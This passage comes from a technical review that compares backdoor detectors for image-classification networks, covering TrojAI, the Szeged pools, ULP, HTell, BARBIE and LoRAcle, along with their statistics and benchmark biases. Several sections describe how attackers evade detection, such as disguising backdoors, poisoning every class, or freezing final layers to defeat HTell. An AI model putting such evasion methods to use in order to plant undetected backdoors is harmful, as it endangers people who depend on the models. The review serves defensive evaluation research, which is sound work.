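The test teams also ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds used image classifiers, but detectors that did well in one round often didn't do well in another. Some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's third-round detectors also did well on the second round, but none did well on the fourth. Some of its fourth-round detectors did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. SRI International's fourth-round detector did well on the fourth round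 but poorly on both earlier ones. A threshold that works on one pool may therefore fail on another, even when the task is similar.

Results can also depend heavily on a detector's other settings. Researchers at NIST, which ran the TrojAI tests, studied a detector from the International Computer Science Institute that ranked third in its round, with an AUROC of 0.987. The detector uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers varied one training setting at a time, retrained the detector with 128 values of that setting, and ran each version on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

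In tests that varied the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones, about 10% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.4% in tests that varied the number of examples needed to split a branch. Very high learning rates seemed riskier for poisoned models, but errors occurred over much of the range, so no region was clearly safe. A second detector, which ranked first with an AUROC of 0.992, was also most sensitive to its learning rate.

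The NIST researchers noticed something similar in a detector for PDF malware classifiers. The networks it misclassified also tended to be those whose scores varied most when the researchers changed a setting. A tester can therefore run a detector with several reasonable settings and treat verdicts that change as uncertain.

Choosing a detector's best setting on the same pool used to score it, as Berta and colleagues did for SODA, hides this variation. It is better to choose every detector's settings on one pool and score the detectors on another.

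### Few poisoned models, many false alarms

Half the models in a Szeged pool are poisoned, but the share among models that people buy or download is probably much lower. This share doesn't affect J, AUROC or the detection rate, but a lower share makes it less likely that a flagged model is poisoned.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are poisoned, and a detector flags 93% of poisoned models and 7% of clean ones. Its J is 0.86, as good as many of the best results on the Szeged pools. But it flags 93 poisoned models and 693 clean ones, so only about 12% of the flagged models are poisoned. A pass is much more reliable, because only 7 of the 9,214 models that pass have a backdoor.

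The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is this low would require testing it on about 320 clean models without a false alarm.

The authority could instead order a second model from any provider whose first model it flags. If the provider poisons every model and the detector's errors on the two orders are independent, two alarms raise the probability of a backdoor from 12% to 64%. The errors won't be independent if the threshold is too low or if the provider's honest training differs from the recipe, since the same problem would then affect both models.

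The low share of poisoned models also affects where the threshold should be. Let $\pi$ be the share of poisoned models, $c_m$ the cost of missing one, and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per model is

$$\pi\,c_m(1-TPR)+(1-\pi)\,c_f\,FPR$$

Maximising J minimises this cost only when $\pi c_m=(1-\pi)c_f$. If 1% of models are poisoned, the threshold with the highest J is right only if missing a backdoor is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for a private check that leads to another test. An authority that publicly accuses companies would need a higher threshold, even though it would miss more backdoors.

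## Results on shared pools with semantic backdoors

On the six main Szeged pools, methods that compared a suspect network with known clean ones found semantic backdoors far more reliably than methods that examined the suspect on its own. The table gives Youden's J from Berta and colleagues' comparison of their own method with earlier ones. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to the adversarial training, and a dash means they didn't run the method on that pool. Their method has five rows because they tried it with five sets of images.

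| Method | Use of known clean networks | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, weaker | CIFAR-10, stronger | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, weaker | Imagenette, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeged, test images | comparison | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Szeged, adversarial images | comparison | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Szeged, inverted images | comparison | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
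| Szeged, training images | comparison | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Szeged, random noise | comparison | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| ModelDiff | comparison | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP, inverted images | threshold only | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SCALE-UP, test images | threshold only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
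| SCALE-UP, training images | threshold only | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| SODA | none | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| K-Arm | none | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| Ex-Ray, test images | none | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, training images | none | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Changing one verdict changes J by 0.07. On a single pool, a method needs a J of at least 0.36 to do significantly better than guessing. SCALE-UP needs 0.50 because its threshold came from the same networks it was scored on.

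No pool has results for all seven methods. SODA and Ex-Ray never ran on the same pool, so the table can't show which is better. Ex-Ray has no results on the Szeged CIFAR-10 pools, but it did very well on the CIFAR-10 networks that Sun and colleagues trained. It gave the four poisoned networks a probability of at least 0.82 of having a backdoor, and the two clean ones at most 0.23. Running it on the Szeged CIFAR-10 pools would help show whether fruit is harder for it than green cars, or whether Imagenette is the problem.

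### How much the clean networks explain

Random noise works surprisingly well as input, given that it contains no fruit or other backdoor picture. Comparing a suspect network's logits on noise with those of clean networks matched or beat every method in the lower half of the table on all six pools. On the standard CIFAR-10 pool, this comparison scored 0.79, while the best method that didn't compare networks scored 0.43.

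Over the six pools, the noise comparison got 130 of 168 verdicts right. SCALE-UP got only 108 right with its best set of images and its tuned threshold. The difference is significant (p ≈ 0.03) even if the two methods never misjudged the same network.

A likely reason is that many of these networks tend to assign unfamiliar pictures, such as noise, to the attacked class. The extra training images in that class may also shift the network's predictions. Either way, a crude comparison with clean networks beat detectors with much more sophisticated searches. Much of ModelDiff's lead over K-Arm therefore probably comes from its use of clean networks, so the lead is weak evidence that its distance measure is well designed. A buyer who can't train clean networks can't use the detectors in the upper half of the table.

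With test images, the Szeged method's lead is too large to be luck. It got 162 of 168 verdicts right, compared with 88 for K-Arm, and 82 of 84 on the three CIFAR-10 pools, compared with 54 for SODA. Results on single pools are less conclusive. On the CIFAR-10 pool with stronger adversarial training, the Szeged method made no mistakes and SODA made five, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

### ModelDiff and plain logit distance

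ModelDiff scored 0.79, 1.00 and 0.86 on the CIFAR-10 pools, but only 0.29, 0.79 and 0.64 on the Imagenette pools. Comparing logits on ordinary test images did at least as well on all six pools and is simpler, since it needs no adversarial images.

The standard Imagenette pool is the only one where the difference is significant by itself. It accounts for 8 of the Szeged method's 17 extra correct verdicts, but the lead doesn't depend on it alone. Without that pool, the Szeged method got 136 of 140 verdicts right and ModelDiff got 127, and the p-value is between 0.004 and 0.05, depending on how many errors the two methods share.

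The two pools that Berta and colleagues didn't use to choose their settings were the CIFAR-10 pool with weaker adversarial training and the Imagenette pool with stronger adversarial training. On these pools, logit distance on test images gave 54 correct verdicts out of 56 and ModelDiff gave 51, which is not a significant difference. The inverted images, which they recommend in their conclusion, gave 52. An authority would still have good reason to prefer logit distance on test images, but it shouldn't expect a gap as large as the one on standard Imagenette.

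It is unclear why ModelDiff did so badly on that pool. The training images and the noise also worked less well on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, so the task may be harder on Imagenette. ModelDiff also ignores which class an adversarial image moves to. If poisoned networks send such images to the attacked class unusually often, the logits would show it, but ModelDiff might miss it. However, this should also hurt ModelDiff on CIFAR-10, where it did fine.

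ModelDiff misclassified ten networks on the standard Imagenette pool. These could be missed backdoors, false positives or a mixture, since Berta and colleagues report the two error rates separately only for their own method. That method showed no consistent bias towards either kind of error.

They also conclude that the authority should ask for adversarial training, because their method did better overall on those pools. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. With test images, their method made 4 mistakes on 56 networks with standard training and 2 on 112 with adversarial training (p ≈ 0.10). With inverted images the results hardly differed, and with noise they were worse under adversarial training. Among the methods that compare networks, ModelDiff improved most, from 18 correct verdicts on standard Imagenette to 25 with weaker adversarial training, but even this falls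 just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06) because the two pools contain different networks.

### Detectors that examine the suspect alone

SODA's score of 0.64 is the only clearly significant result among the detectors that don't use known clean networks, so it probably did detect something in that pool. It scored only 0.14 and 0.07 on the other CIFAR-10 pools, but these differences could be due to chance. It gave 23 correct verdicts on the pool where it scored 0.64, compared with 16 on the pool with weaker adversarial training (p = 0.08) and 15 on the standard pool (p = 0.04).

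If the difference is real, the size of the backdoor set doesn't explain it well. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues added generated pictures to the backdoor set as well as to the ordinary training data, and a larger backdoor set might leave a stronger trace in the final layer, which SODA analyzes. But both adversarially trained pools had these extra pictures, and SODA did well on only one. The two pools differ in the strength of their adversarial training. Training another pool with the stronger setting and running SODA again with the same parameters could test whether that matters.

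K-Arm's best result, 0.36, would be barely significant if only one pool had been tested, and K-Arm was tested on six. A detector that guessed would score that well on at least one of six pools about 23% of the time. K-Arm did just as badly on the relabelled pictures that Sun and colleagues used, with a J of 0.07. Two teams using different networks and different kinds of semantic backdoor therefore found K-Arm close to useless, which is better evidence than either result alone, although each team was promoting a competing method.

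Ex-Ray also did little better than chance. It got 46 of 84 Imagenette verdicts right when its example images came from the test set, and 49 when they came from the training set. Coin flips would get at least 49 right about 8% of the time. DFTND's three zeros are due only to its default cutoff.

SCALE-UP's 18 results are all above zero, but their average of 0.25 is close to the chance level for a tuned threshold. Berta and colleagues describe SODA's performance as reasonably good in some scenarios, but the results from only one pool support that.

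### A backdoor in every class

When every class has a backdoor, no class stands out for SODA to detect. Berta and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with the stronger adversarial training. The backdoors were somewhat less effective than single ones, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.86 in the standard pool and 0.70 in the adversarially trained pool.

SODA's J was 0.14 and 0.21, neither significantly better than guessing. On the adversarially trained pool, its correct verdicts fell from 23 to 17. The clean networks were the same as before, and SODA examines each network separately, so its false alarms shouldn't have changed. Unless Berta and colleagues reported a different SODA setting for this test, SODA lost all six verdicts by missing backdoors that it had found when only one class was attacked.

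Their own method made no errors with test, adversarial, inverted or training images, and scored 0.79 and 0.86 with noise. An authority with reference networks could therefore easily catch an attacker who tries to evade SODA this way, but a buyer without them would find this harder.

### Disguised backdoors and Universal Litmus Patterns

An attacker can also train a poisoned network to behave like a clean one on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues built a more varied test for this case, again on Imagenette. It has 25 clean networks and 25 poisoned ones, and 15 of the poisoned ones are disguised this way. They also tested ULP on this set, because they had 180 other networks to train ULP on.

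Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, treat backdoor detection as an ordinary classification problem in which the things to classify are networks. They start with many networks known to be clean or poisoned. They then train a few images $z_1,\dots,z_M$ together with a simple classifier $h$, which sees only the networks' logits on those images:

$$\min_{z,h}\ \sum_{n}\ell\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m}R(z_m)$$

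Here $f_n(z_m)$ is the logits of training network $n$ on image $m$, and $c_n$ indicates whether the network is clean or poisoned. $R$ penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With ten images and ten classes, the classifier receives 100 numbers for each network. Checking a new network takes about 18 milliseconds on CIFAR-10.

With ten trained images, ULP reached an AUROC of 1.00 on patch backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks. Ten random noise images gave only 0.59, so training the images mattered. On handwritten digits, however, a single noise image gave 0.94. Noise can evidently expose a poisoned network in simple tasks, much as it did in the Szeged pools.

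Berta and colleagues say, in fairness to ULP, that it assumes the same trigger pattern in the training and test networks, a condition their pool doesn't meet. Kolouri and colleagues required less than this. They made 20 small patches, used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks, and ULP still worked. On traffic signs, the test networks also had pairs of attacked classes that the training networks didn't.

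All their backdoors were small patches, and in the main tests the training and test patches for each task were the same size. Even a modest change in size lowered ULP's AUROC on traffic signs. It scored 0.83 when trained on 7 × 7 patches and tested on 5 × 5 ones, and 0.80 the other way round. With patches of the same size, five images gave 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture. Kolouri and colleagues think that each trained image turns into a collection of many possible triggers. Such a collection can cover new patches fairly well, but it is much harder to see how ten images could cover any kind of object an attacker might choose from ImageNet.

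ULP was also short of data. Kolouri and colleagues trained it on 800 networks for CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 for some other tasks, compared with 180 here. These are the results on the 50 test networks, with all 180 networks available for calibration or training:

| Method | J | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Szeged, inverted images | 0.72 | 43 |
| Szeged, test images | 0.48 | 37 |
| ULP | 0.28 | 32 |
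| Ex-Ray, training images | 0.08 | 27 |
| K-Arm | 0.00 | 25 |
| Ex-Ray, test images | −0.04 | 24 |

Guessing would give at least 32 correct verdicts about 3% of the time, so ULP seems to have learned something that carries over between semantic backdoors. It did significantly worse than the inverted images, regardless of how many errors they shared. The five-verdict difference between ULP and the test images is not significant. The inverted images may or may not be better than the test images here, because the p-value for that comparison could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.26, depending on which networks each misjudged.

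In separate pools of only clean networks and networks with disguised backdoors, the inverted images did clearly better than the alternatives when the disguise was strongest. They also worked when the authority had set its threshold on ordinary poisoned networks, without knowing that the provider would use a disguise. But Berta and colleagues dropped the least successful attacks from part of this analysis, so some of these results come from fewer than 14 poisoned networks.

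The best choice of images depends on the provider. Test images did slightly better on the main pools, with 162 correct verdicts to 155 for inverted images, but inverted images look safer against a provider who knows the test. Berta and colleagues report no ModelDiff results for disguised backdoors. This is the most important gap in their comparison, because ModelDiff was the only competitor that came close on the main pools.

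### Other architectures and datasets

The Szeged method is less consistent outside the main pools. Berta and colleagues tried three other architectures on CIFAR-10: WideResNet, ConvNeXt V2 and a vision transformer (ViT). They also trained ResNet-18s on Imagewoof, a dataset of dog breeds, and on the 100 faces from VGGFace2. All these networks had standard training.

| Images compared | WideResNet | ConvNeXt V2 | ViT | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
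|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Training | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

The team had already fixed the distance and aggregation, so these pools are a better test of the method than the ones it used to choose those settings. Adversarial images average 0.80, test images 0.76 and training images 0.73. Inverted images average only 0.46 and are no better than guessing on ConvNeXt and on faces. Noise, which did well on the main pools, averages 0.14.

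Berta and colleagues suggest that the inverted images may have failed on faces because those networks had no adversarial training, but they say the result needs further study. The lack of adversarial training can't be the whole reason, because the inverted images scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the standard CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools.

Low accuracy doesn't explain the weak results either. The dog networks were only 78% accurate, so clean ones probably disagree on many test images, which could hide a backdoor's effect. But the vision transformers were only 82% accurate, and test images separated the clean ones from the backdoored ones perfectly. The face networks were 96% accurate, yet only 21 of 28 verdicts based on test images were right.

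Berta and colleagues consider the method robust to the dataset because each dataset has some set of images that works well, and the authority is free to choose it. For faces, that would be the training images, with a J of 0.71. That is far too high to result only from picking the best of five results, but the best of five still tends to overstate how well the same choice will do on new networks. The authority should therefore check its choice on networks it hasn't used, which means training more than 28 networks.

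They ran none of the other detectors on these five pools, so the low scores on dogs and faces might mean either that the Szeged method is poorly suited to them or that every method would score low there.

### Whose comparison it is

The team behind the winning method also ran the comparison. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) classes comparisons as informal and biased towards a new method when they appear in the paper that introduces it. It reserves the term "neutral" for studies whose main subject is the comparison and whose authors have no stake in the result.

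*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* measured this bias in bioinformatics. New methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but in only 64% of 77 later comparisons by people who were neutral about the two methods. If backdoor research is similar, a new method will almost always win in its own paper, though new methods also tend to be somewhat better than older ones.

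*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* lists three common causes of this bias: choosing data that suit the new method, choosing settings that suit it, and tuning it on the comparison data. The Szeged study is open to criticism on all three. The team designed the pools around a customer who can train clean networks, used the adversarial training it recommends in four of the six main pools, and tuned its method on four of them. None of this requires intent to mislead, and the team discloses all of it.

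But some of the team's choices helped competing detectors. For example, the team reported SODA's best setting and tuned SCALE-UP's threshold on the same networks used to test it. This makes their failures more convincing. If SCALE-UP stays near chance even with a tuned threshold, this version of it is unlikely to do better in a fairer test. K-Arm and DFTND had no such help, and ModelDiff ran only with its defaults, so a more careful setup might improve their results.

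*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* recommends that a neutral team be about equally familiar with every method, or else involve the original developers so that each method runs under the best conditions. Here, the developers of ModelDiff and K-Arm could choose their settings on one pool and have someone else score them on another. This would take little extra compute because the networks are already trained.

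*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) proposes a more demanding check, which is to take two methods that each did well in their own authors' tests and test each under the other's design. SODA has undergone half of such a swap, scoring a perfect 1.00 on the networks that Sun and colleagues trained and between 0.07 and 0.64 on the Szeged pools.

Nobody has reported running the Szeged method on Sun and colleagues' networks. They trained only one clean network for each of seven combinations of dataset and architecture, so a tester who wanted 14 clean networks for each combination would have to train 91 more. The method could well do worse on these networks than on the Szeged pools, because relabelling a few green cars changes the training data much less than adding 2,500 pictures of fruit. The poisoned network may be no further from the clean ones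 than they are from each other.

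## How the ranking changes on other pools

K-Arm did little better than guessing on the Szeged pools, but in another team's test it identified the attacker's target class in 80% of poisoned networks. MM-BD did equally well in that test but came second to last in a third test. The detectors were the same, so differences between the tests must have changed the results. Most of these tests used added patterns instead of natural pictures, but they also differed in their networks, thresholds and criteria for a correct answer.

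### Eight detectors on the HTell benchmark

Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven other detectors on 1,350 poisoned and 232 clean networks from their benchmark. Three of the seven (DQ, FreeEagle and BARBIE) work on the later layers. DQ checks whether the final-layer weights for one class have an unusually high average. FreeEagle searches for internal activations that represent each class, then checks the network's outputs on them for anomalies.

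HTell also works on the last layers but doesn't search. It feeds in $N$ random sets of activations and, for most architectures, averages the probability $p_{n,i}$ that the network gives each class $i$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}$$

If the largest class average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the network and reports that class as the target. In a ten-class network that favored no class on random activations, every average would be about 0.1.

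These are the results, with Youden's J calculated in two ways:

| Detector | Poisoned networks detected | Clean networks flagged | J, all networks pooled | J, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.2% | 15.1% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
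| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| DFTND | 7.3% | 9.1% | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Second place depends on whether each network or each dataset counts equally, and neither choice is obviously right. Traffic-sign networks make up 62% of the poisoned networks, so they dominate the pooled figures. With equal weight for each dataset, DQ drops from second to fifth and Neural Cleanse moves up to second. Most of that change comes from 40 networks trained on handwritten digits, where Neural Cleanse made no mistakes and DQ flagged more clean networks than poisoned ones.

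The printed total detection rate for Neural Cleanse, 47%, also looks wrong, because it is lower than the rate on any of the four datasets (100%, 53%, 54% and 61%). Weighting those rates by the number of networks gives about 56%, and the same calculation reproduces the printed totals for FeatureRE, DQ, FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE. With 56%, Neural Cleanse would have a pooled J of about 0.41, practically the same as DQ's.

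BARBIE had an easier task than the other methods because it detects only whether a network has a backdoor, while the others also had to identify the right target class. This makes BARBIE's detection rate look better by comparison, but it doesn't affect the false alarms that make its J so low.

For traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which account for 83% of the poisoned networks, Yu and colleagues shortened the search by running Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DFTND only on the "putative target class". If that was the attacker's actual class, the three methods had a large advantage. But Neural Cleanse normally compares all the classes, so its score is for a different version of the method from the one its inventors tested.

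DFTND failed in the Szeged study, where it ran with its default cutoff. Here it did no better than guessing even with thresholds tuned for each combination of dataset and architecture, so a bad cutoff is probably not its only problem.

### What HTell responds to

Class imbalance, rather than the backdoor, could explain some of HTell's detections, but some other tests by Yu and colleagues make it unlikely to explain all of them. With only 1% of the training images poisoned, HTell still found 43 of 48 patch backdoors. It also found all 64 backdoors from DFBA, an attack that edits a trained network's weights and uses no poisoned images, and it flagged none of the 64 clean networks.

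HTell's near-perfect score depends on the attacker not knowing about the detector. An attacker can train a clean network, freeze its final layers, and then plant the backdoor by training only the earlier ones. HTell's detection rate against this attack was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, and the attack reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random activations into an earlier layer raised the detection rate to about 90%, but an attacker who expected that could presumably freeze more layers.

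HTell also needs random activations suited to the architecture. For EfficientNet, values from a normal distribution gave a detection rate of 97% with no false alarms, while values from a uniform distribution gave 63% with 10% false alarms. For ResNet-18, the uniform distribution worked better. So although HTell needs no images, setting it up requires known networks of each architecture, which someone checking an unusual model may not have.

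### BARBIE's false alarms

BARBIE wrongly flagged 59% of clean networks in this test. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues had reported false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.7% on their four main datasets, with 200 clean networks per dataset. They also detected at least 91% of networks with backdoors that work on images from every class.

BARBIE measures how strongly one class dominates another inside the network. It takes internal activations $v_b$ that the network assigns to class $b$, mixes in activations $v_k$ from class $k$, and finds the smallest share $\beta$ that changes the label to $k$:

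$$RCS_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta : f_c((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k)=k\}$$

Here $f_c$ is the later part of the network, and RCS stands for relative competition score. If a mixture needs 70% horse activations before the network stops classifying it as a ship, the score from ship to horse is 0.7. In an early experiment with real images, two classes in a clean network averaged 0.52 and 0.44. A patch that worked on every class raised the target class's average score to 0.65, while a trigger generated separately for each image lowered it to 0.17. BARBIE therefore treats both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious.

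The finished method doesn't need images because it generates the activations by optimisation. It calculates averages, differences and summary statistics from the scores for every pair of classes, giving 127 numbers for a ten-class network. It then compares each number with the range found in networks known to be clean.

This makes the number of clean networks important. If a tester has $m$ of them, another clean network will fall outside their range on any one measure with probability $2/(m+1)$, because it is equally likely to take any place in the order. Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean networks per dataset, which gives 3%. Yu and colleagues had 150 for tuning the rival detectors, spread over 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight for each. With seven, the probability is 25%. BARBIE checks 127 measures, so the chance that at least one is out of range is higher.

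BARBIE widens the ranges to limit such false alarms. Without the widening, its false positive rates in the original tests were 16% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues used a different amount of widening for each dataset, and the right amount for a new dataset is hard to know in advance. Their printed formula would narrow the ranges, because it multiplies the upper limits by factors that never exceed 1 on the main datasets, so the published code is a better guide for reimplementing BARBIE.

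Yu and colleagues blame the variety of the clean networks, which may also play a part. Their other tests don't show whether variety or the number of reference networks matters more. In a test on two tasks, they trained another 40 clean networks to set BARBIE's ranges, and it flagged 6 of 60 clean ones. But those networks were small classifiers built on pretrained image encoders, so they may also have varied less. In a test with 8-bit networks, BARBIE flagged only 3 of 20, even though its ranges were set with just ten clean networks across two architectures. A better test would give BARBIE 7, 20 and then 60 references from the same set of clean networks.

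### Naming a target is not the same as detecting a backdoor

K-Arm did well in a different kind of test, in which Arazzi and Nocera gave each method poisoned networks and counted how often it ranked the attacker's class first. K-Arm did so in 79.6% of cases, MM-BD in 80.0% and Neural Cleanse in 35.1%. Their own method, LoRAcle, did so in 86.7%.

LoRAcle briefly trains a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter, once for each class. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding an update $\Delta W$ that has far fewer adjustable values than $W$. Arazzi and Nocera expect a network that has already learned a shortcut to the class to need only a small update that points in much the same direction as its existing weights. They measure the update's relative size and its cosine similarity with $W$:

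$$E_c=\frac{\|\Delta W_c\|}{\|W\|},\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|\Delta W_c\|}$$

They standardise both across the classes, subtract the size from the similarity, and name the class with the highest result.

LoRAcle's lead over K-Arm and MM-BD is not statistically significant. The printed margins of error are consistent with 405 test networks for LoRAcle but only about 90 for each of the other two, and with samples that small, a gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. The three methods also weren't tested on exactly the same set of networks.

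More importantly, every network in the ranking test was poisoned, so a method that always picks some class can do well even if it would also flag every clean network. LoRAcle picks a class once from real images and once from images it generates, and counts a match as a confident detection. The two picks matched in 69.7% of 89 poisoned networks, and 98.4% of those matches were correct, for a detection rate of about 69%. They also matched in 12 of 48 clean networks, a false positive rate of 25%. LoRAcle's J as a backdoor detector is therefore about 0.44, much less impressive than 86.7%.

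There is no such figure for K-Arm, so its 79.6% can't be compared with its J on the Szeged pools. But 79.6% is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so K-Arm does find something real in networks with patches, blended patterns and warps. This makes it more plausible that natural triggers caused its failure in Szeged. Berta and colleagues could test this with their existing results by counting how often K-Arm's best trigger leads to the attacked class.

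The same distinction helps explain why results on Narcissus differ so much. This attack adds a faint pattern to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. Arazzi and Nocera tested whether detectors could identify the target class on CIFAR-10. K-Arm ranked it first in none of four networks, and MM-BD and LoRAcle each did so in one. They conclude that the attack leaves no signal above the noise. Yet BARBIE detected 97% of Narcissus networks on CIFAR-10 in its original test and 9 of 10 when Yu and colleagues ran it. A variant of HTell that compares a network with the average of clean ones detected all 10.

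So Narcissus leaves a trace, though it may not reveal the target class. BARBIE and the HTell variant only had to detect whether the network was poisoned, and they also had clean reference networks, which K-Arm and MM-BD lacked. Either advantage could explain the gap. Testing LoRAcle's scores with the same clean references, and only on whether a network is poisoned, would help separate the two explanations.

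### One source class or all of them

The experiments by Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of the attack better than comparisons between papers can, because they ran Neural Cleanse and MM-BD with the same settings, dataset and architecture. For each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, they planted one version that works on images from every other class and one that works on images from a single source class.

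| | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, every source class | 63% | 78% | 86% |
| Detection, one source class | 47% | 33% | 66% |
| False alarms on clean networks | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| J, every source class | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| J, one source class | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

MM-BD finds more broad backdoors than Neural Cleanse, but its large lead in J disappears when the attacker targets a single source class, where Neural Cleanse finds more. The choice of source classes is probably the main cause, since the thresholds, architectures and people running the test stayed the same. The poisoning rates did change for some attacks, because the team chose the lowest rate that worked for each. MM-BD with CSO, an addition that makes a detector avoid a class's normal features, ranked first in both cases.

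The dataset can matter just as much. Neural Cleanse missed every Bpp backdoor on CIFAR-10 but found every one on traffic signs. On a 40-class version of TinyImageNet, it wrongly flagged clean networks in 90% of trials, compared with 28% on CIFAR-10. These tests also used different architectures, so the differences could come from the images, the number of classes or the architectures.

The poisoning rate also changes the results. In Arazzi and Nocera's tests on CIFAR-10, LoRAcle's list of suspected classes included the real target in 96% of networks when 20% of the training images were poisoned, but in only 42% when 1% were. At the lower rate, the list contained about three of the ten classes on average, so LoRAcle did barely better than picking three at random, which would include the target 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues found BadNets patches with UNICORN, another trigger search,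 in 54% of trials at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The UNICORN paper had reported 95% at a rate of 5%.

### Architecture and the number of classes

DQ shows how misleading a pool with one architecture could be. Yu and colleagues planted eight kinds of patch in CIFAR-10 networks and ran DQ on five architectures:

| Architecture | Poisoned networks detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 10% |
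| ResNet-18 | 97% | 0% |
| EfficientNet | 59% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 3% | 0% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 0% | 10% |

DQ, which takes less than a millisecond per network, would look like an excellent detector on a pool of ResNet-18s but useless on PreactResNet-18s, a closely related architecture with its layers in a slightly different order. The task, patches and attack method were the same, so the architecture must have caused most of the difference. All the main Szeged pools consist of ResNet-18s, so their ranking could be just as specific to that architecture. Weight analysis performed just as unevenly across TrojAI's rounds, which also differed in task.

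The number of classes can even reverse the meaning of a score. Arazzi and Nocera tried LoRAcle on two poisoned networks with 200 classes, and its usual rule ranked the attacker's class 180th in one and 132nd in the other. They explain that the target class normally needs an unusually small update, but here it needed an unusually large one. With $K$ classes and a poisoning rate of $\rho$, the target class ends up with a share of the training images of

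$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With ten classes and a poisoning rate of 20%, the target class makes up 28% of the training data, nearly three times its normal share. With 200 classes and a rate of 10%, it makes up about 21 times its normal share. Arazzi and Nocera think a class this large and varied is too much for the network to represent compactly.

When they changed the rule to count deviations in either direction and used a larger adapter, the target class moved up to first and second place. But they knew which class was the target when they made the change, and they tested only two networks. The new rule also lowered LoRAcle's score on the original tests from 86.7% to 78.3%. A tester with an unfamiliar network wouldn't know which rule to use.

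### The same detector run by different teams

Detection rates can differ between papers even when the attack and dataset look the same. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected 8% of the CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with a patch that worked on every class, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It detected none of the patched traffic-sign networks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it detected the CIFAR-10 patch in 90% of trials, even though it also had to name the target class.

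A badly chosen threshold can't easily explain the low detection rate. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold on 30% of the networks to detect as many backdoors as possible with fewer than 5% false alarms, which would have worked if the scores had separated backdoored networks from clean ones. A detection rate close to the false positive rate suggests that the scores were nearly meaningless at that threshold. Neural Cleanse was designed to find small patches, so the result looks like a failed positive control. The architecture was different (VGG-16 instead of ResNet-18) and the patches may have been too, which could explain the result, but so could an installation fault. The 8% is therefore not reliable evidence about the method itself.

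MM-BD's results are easier to compare because three teams ran it on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. It detected the BadNets patch in 82% of Yang and colleagues' trials, and it identified the correct class in all of Arazzi and Nocera's networks backdoored with patches, blended patterns or warps. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it detected only 25% of the networks backdoored with patches.

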